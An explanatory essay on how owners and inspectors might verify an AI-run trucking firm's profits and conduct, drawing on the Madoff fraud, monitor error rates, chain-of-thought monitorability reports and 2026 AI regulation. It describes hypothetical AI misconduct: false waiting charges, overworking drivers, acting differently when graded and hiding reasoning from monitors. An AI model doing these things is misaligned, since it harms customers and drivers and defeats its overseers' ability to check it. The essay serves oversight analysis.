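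Inspectors can test how an AI-run firm makes decisions more easily than they could at Madoff's firm, because they can give a saved copy of its planning system last year's orders and see what it does. This works only if the firm kept the exact version it used. A live trial is better evidence, because old orders don't show how customers and rivals would have reacted to different plans.

Passing the trial shows that the AI systems can do the work, but not that they earned last year's profit that way. They may also behave more carefully during a trial, as some models seem to when they expect to be graded. Failing could mean that the profit never came from planning, or only that fuel prices, demand or the model had changed since.

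### When every figure is correct

A business that has to pay wages and fuel bills will eventually run short of cash if it invents profits. In an AI-run firm that has operated for several years, the more likely problem may therefore be real profits earned by unwanted means, and a check of balances cannot show how profits were earned.

Even the version with better planning could hide misconduct. US rules allow most truck drivers 11 hours of driving before a long rest. If the AI systems pushed drivers past that limit, every load, invoice and payment could still be genuine, and the firm would pass all the earlier checks.

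Inspectors examining the firm's conduct could begin by tracing who paid the extra $30 million. In the version with false charges, half came from additional loads and half from customers billed for waiting that never happened. The inspectors would then randomly sample decisions that could have lost somebody money or put them in danger, and ask the people affected. Drivers know how long they worked, suppliers know when the firm paid them, and mechanics know which repairs it postponed.

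Inspectors need large samples to catch rare violations. If one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample contains none of these decisions is 74% for a sample of 300 and 5% for a sample of 3,000. An AI-run firm may make millions of decisions a year, so its inspectors will probably need AI systems to read most of the records.

### Where the financial comparison breaks down

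Renaissance's staff judged Madoff partly by what they could do themselves. Human ability is a poor guide to what AI systems can do, because they already do some work that no person could. The rival's trucks run empty for 20% of their miles under good human planners, but a better planner might cut that to 10%. Limits set by arithmetic, physics and law still hold, so no planner can load a truck for more than 100% of its miles.

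An AI-run firm may also control nearly all the records of its own work, as Leeson did. In the trucking company, a single AI model might plan the routes, write the invoices and explain both to the owners. If the owners divide these jobs among agents that are all copies of one model, the duties are less separate than if they were divided among different people.

AI checkers may share the same faults. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. Suppose a checker misses 20% of serious violations. Adding a second checker with the same miss rate but unrelated faults would reduce the misses to 4%. If the second is a copy of the first and overlooks 90% of the violations the first missed, the two together still miss 18%.

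Owners can choose a checker from a different developer, though models trained on similar data may still share faults. Owners can also plant known violations among the records and count how many each checker finds. Human reviewers should examine some of the cases the AI checkers passed, as well as those they flagged.

### Why the system's own explanation is weaker evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. If the trucking company's billing system wrote that it was adding a charge for waiting that never happened, a monitor could stop the invoice. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several leading AI companies and AISI described such monitoring as a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it was fragile.

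AISI, which tests AI models before their release, found in a December 2026 report that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the report's technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Newer models can generally do harder reasoning without writing it down, and they have more control over what they write. A clean written explanation therefore shows less about what produced a decision.

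OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces these changes to ordinary progress. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Later reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

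Suppose a monitor that reads written reasoning flags 80% of dishonest firms and 1% of honest ones. If an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a firm is dishonest, a clean result lowers that to about 2%. If the monitor flags only 40% of dishonest firms, the same result lowers it to about 6%. Owners who keep treating the two results alike will become overconfident without noticing any change in the reports.

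Written reasoning can still be useful when it reveals wrongdoing, since an honest system has little reason to describe a fraud it is not committing. Winter (2026) makes the legal case in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability. This gives the trucking company a reason to prefer systems that leave checkable records, even if they earn somewhat less.

### Stop, restrict or carry on?

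When an early check fails, the owners have to decide what to do while the inspection continues. Suppose the inspection will take another month, and stopping every truck for that month would cost $15 million. If the firm is behaving badly, a month of normal operation would do $60 million of harm to its owners, customers and drivers, all of which a full stop would prevent.

The owners could also halve the firm's operations, which would cost $7.5 million and prevent half of the harm. Or they could let the trucks run but require a person's approval for new charges, price changes and large payments. Suppose this restriction costs $2 million and also prevents half of the harm. The table gives the average total cost of each choice, in millions of dollars.

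| Chance that the firm is behaving badly | Carry on | Halve operations | Restrict risky decisions | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 10% | 6 | 10.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 25% | 15 | 15 | 9.5 | 15 |
| 60% | 36 | 25.5 | 20 | 15 |

The loss from halving operations is always the average of the losses from carrying on and stopping, so halving is never better than both. It makes sense mainly for an owner who could survive half the loss from a disaster but not all of it, which may be why Renaissance kept half its stake in Madoff. The targeted restriction is the best choice when the chance of bad conduct is between about 7% and 43%. Its advantage would disappear if the owners misjudged which decisions were risky.

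In 2026, AISI paused only its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took action against real people. It named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made the changes by October 1 and could resume most of its evaluations. Naming the conditions in advance makes it harder to restart simply because the pause has become inconvenient.

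Owners may choose badly even with good estimates, because others bear some of the harm. If the owners bear only $20 million of the $60 million, a full stop saves them money compared with carrying on only if the chance of bad conduct exceeds 75%. The threshold falls to 25% when everyone's losses are counted. This is a reason to let someone other than the owners order a restriction.

An inspection that finds nothing can also do harm if people read too much into it, as investors did when the SEC cleared Madoff. A clean report on the trucking company should list the questions the inspectors asked, the outside records they used and the model versions they examined. If the firm installs a new model the following month, the report is still evidence that last year's profit was real, but it is much weaker evidence of how the firm behaves now.

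### What the rules require

Most AI rules and proposals in late 2026 concern developers, the companies that build the models. The trucking company is a deployer, a business that uses the models.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. It can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, request access to the source code, and restrict the model's sale in the EU. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents.

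Most of the duties that the same law places on deployers apply when they use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as judging job applicants or borrowers. Deployers will have to provide human oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months, but the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or later. The high-risk list includes software that monitors drivers' performance, but not software that plans routes or bills for freight.

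The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments at the federal level. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House on independent audits, internal controls and board-level reviews. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it included no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since promised to hire external auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

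The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of Congress, would go much further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would also let the government block dangerous models. The sponsors' outline includes incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organizations instead of government testers.

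Under both approaches, it matters whom the checker answers to, which people should also have asked about Madoff's auditor. Staff at the US government's AI evaluation center have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this arrangement has raised doubts about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A draft bill from Anthropic would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Even if payment did not depend on the results, an evaluator might still want to please the client in order to be rehired.

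The Anthropic draft would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft would require confidential channels for reporting critical safety incidents and catastrophic risks from developers' own use of their models. If a trucking company overcharged its customers by $15 million, the harm would be far below such thresholds.

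In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AISI offers to help developers agree on good practices that could later become formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

The EU law would not make anyone check whether an AI-run firm's profits are real or how it earned them, and neither would the SAFE AI draft, as its sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe it. Ordinary law partly fills this gap, because financial auditors examine accounts, and transport, tax and competition authorities can investigate violations. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so an overcharged customer might have a claim, but only after discovering the overcharge.

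Testing the model can't replace inspecting the firm. The same model may behave differently under different instructions or in a team, and the trucking company's owners choose the instructions and the team. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Drift in the trucking company would appear during use, when the firm and the people it deals with would hold most of the evidence.

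### Should outperformance trigger an inspection?

None of these rules would send inspectors to a firm simply because its results were exceptionally good, but there is a case for doing so. Profit is easy to observe, and firms with very high profits often handle enough money or goods to do great harm. The inspection is also affordable, at $300,000, or 1% of the trucking company's extra profit. A fixed rule would protect inspectors from the pressure to leave a successful firm alone, which Barings' managers apparently felt.

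The case against treating exceptional performance as a warning sign is that it may soon be normal. Suppose 30 of 1,000 firms conceal something important. If people run all the firms, perhaps 2% of the honest ones and 20% of the dishonest ones triple their best rival's profit. A firm that does so then has about a 24% chance of being dishonest. If capable AI systems run all the firms, perhaps 60% of the honest ones and 80% of the dishonest ones triple the best human rival's profit. The chance that such a firm is dishonest is then only about 4%, barely above the 3% for all firms.

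With those numbers, the rule would flag 606 firms, 582 of them honest. Stopping them all for a month, at $15 million each, would cost about $9 billion. Asking their banks and customers to confirm the accounts, at perhaps $50,000 each, would cost about $30 million. So even a poor rule may justify a cheap check, though it could not justify stopping every firm it flags. The rule would also miss six of the 30 dishonest firms, and an honest firm might hold back its performance to avoid attention.

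Comparing AI-run firms with each other would make exceptional results rare again. But firms using the same model may commit the same misconduct. If most of them added false waiting charges, an honest firm would stand out for its low profits.

A better trigger is a result that the stated method can't explain, such as the $90 million profit or an empty share that warehouse records contradict. Neither depends on what human managers can do. Some inspections should also be random, because a careful offender can keep its results believable. A dishonest firm has a 59% chance of escaping inspection for five years if inspectors randomly choose 10% of firms each year, and a 17% chance if they choose 30%.
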